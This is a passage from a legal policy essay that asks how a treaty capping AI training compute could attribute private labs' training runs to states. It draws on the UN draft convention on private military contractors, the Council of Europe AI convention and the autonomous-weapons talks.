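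For commercial runs, the treaty could oblige each government to ban private training above the cap and take reasonable steps to enforce the ban. This would be less drastic than treating every lab's conduct as the state's. A government that ignored an oversized run would breach its own obligation, while one that a lab had deceived despite proper inspections would not. The injured state would have to prove the government's negligence, but that burden is reasonable if it makes the obligation one that governments might accept.

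The treaty would have to define a training run, whatever attribution rule it adopts. Suppose a ministry pays one lab to train a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations and a second lab to train the same model further with another 6 × 10²⁶. Each lab stays within the cap, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations exceeds it. Even if both labs' work counts as the ministry's, there is no breach unless the treaty counts the two stages as one run.

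### What governments accepted for military contractors

Governments have already had a chance to adopt a sweeping rule for PMSCs. The UN's working group on mercenaries proposed a convention in 2010, and the UN Human Rights Council's *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011) is the version prepared for governments. Under Article 4, each state "bears responsibility for the military and security activities of PMSCs" registered or operating in its jurisdiction, whether or not it hired them. This rule is much closer to the Outer Space Treaty than to the Montreux Document.

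The draft would have covered much of what labs now do. It defined military services to include intelligence, satellite surveillance, technical support to armed forces and "any kind of knowledge transfer with military applications". But Article 9 would have forbidden states to outsource intelligence or military knowledge transfer, so a lab advising the Pentagon on AI would have been supplying a service that the convention both regulated and banned. Article 4 would not have covered the lab's training runs for commercial customers, because they are not military or security activities.

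Article 4 also might not have covered the government that hired a company. If a government hired an American lab to run AI agents from a data center in Norway, the article would have covered the United States and Norway, but the injured state would have needed the general rules to hold the hiring government responsible. It is also unclear whether "bears responsibility" meant that every violation by a company would count as the state's own act. The draft separately required states to train the companies they hired, license them and hold them to account. Those duties are compatible with full attribution, but they could also mean that the drafters had supervision in mind.

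Governments never adopted the draft. On 1 October 2010 the UN Human Rights Council voted 32 to 12, with three abstentions, to set up a group of governments to consider the possibility of international rules, including binding ones. The Council's *Open-ended intergovernmental working group* (2010) records that China, Russia, Brazil and Pakistan voted in favor, while the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea voted against. Switzerland, which had helped start the Montreux process, abstained. A vote in favor committed a state only to further talks, so the result doesn't show which governments supported or opposed Article 4 in particular. But the United States and China, the two countries with the leading AI labs, disagreed on whether even to discuss a binding text.

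The early efforts deadlocked, especially over whether the rules should be binding, according to Opinio Juris' *Playing Regulatory Catch-up* (2025). The current group's mandate postponed that dispute by calling for a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof". Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025) notes that the Council later extended the mandate to October 2026.

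The group held its seventh session from 27 to 30 April 2026 and discussed a revised fifth draft. DCAF's *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) reports that some governments thought parts of the text were incompatible with their domestic law or existing international obligations, and that others feared it would unnecessarily burden companies operating lawfully in their countries. In July, DCAF, a Geneva center that works on the oversight of armed forces and police, was still calling for the text to define the responsibility of individuals, their superiors, companies and states.

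European parliamentarians who want binding rules have also concentrated on supervision. In December 2024 the Assembly's legal affairs committee unanimously adopted Orlando's draft resolution, which notes that the general law sets a high threshold for attribution, described as effective control. (This leaves out Article 5, which requires no control.) The draft's minimum requirements cover matters such as licensing, vetting, training and investigations, and none would lower the threshold.

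The committee was less strict when it considered Russia. It held Russia fully responsible for Wagner's abuses in Ukraine because of Russia's acknowledged links with the group, its financial and operational support, the use of pardoned convicts as fighters, and coordination with regular troops. The draft resolution does not examine Wagner's operations one by one, as a court applying the effective control test would have to.

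These negotiations suggest that governments will readily restate existing law and accept some duties of supervision, but will resist taking responsibility for companies they did not hire. An AI treaty might still go further. Many countries where PMSCs work have no comparable industry, so a strict rule would burden some governments and mainly protect others. Under a training cap, the United States and China would each have labs to restrain and want the other's labs covered. Both would then have a reason to accept a stricter rule, if they could check compliance without exposing their military programs.

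### Attribution in AI agreements

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to apply the convention to AI activities by public authorities "or private actors acting on their behalf". Each party must also address the risks of other private AI activity, but may choose whether to do so by applying the convention's obligations or by using other measures.

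This clause determines which activities the convention covers, so it partly serves as an attribution rule. It would cover a lab that decided welfare claims for a ministry, for example. But "acting on their behalf" could mean exercising public power, following instructions or simply working under a contract, and the clause does not specify which. It would also have little effect on labs' contracts with the Pentagon, because the convention excludes national defense and does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

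In November 2023 governments asked an expert group to formulate elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva in November 2026, they agreed to start developing the rules and gave experts two years to draw up the text. The expert group had agreed in 2022 that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts involving such weapons. That restates Article 1 of the Articles on State Responsibility and leaves attribution to the general rules. If the new rules restrict only the use of these weapons, the general rules may be enough, since the users will mostly be soldiers. If they also restrict development, negotiators will have to decide whether a lab that trains a targeting model under a defense contract is developing the weapon for itself or on behalf of the state.
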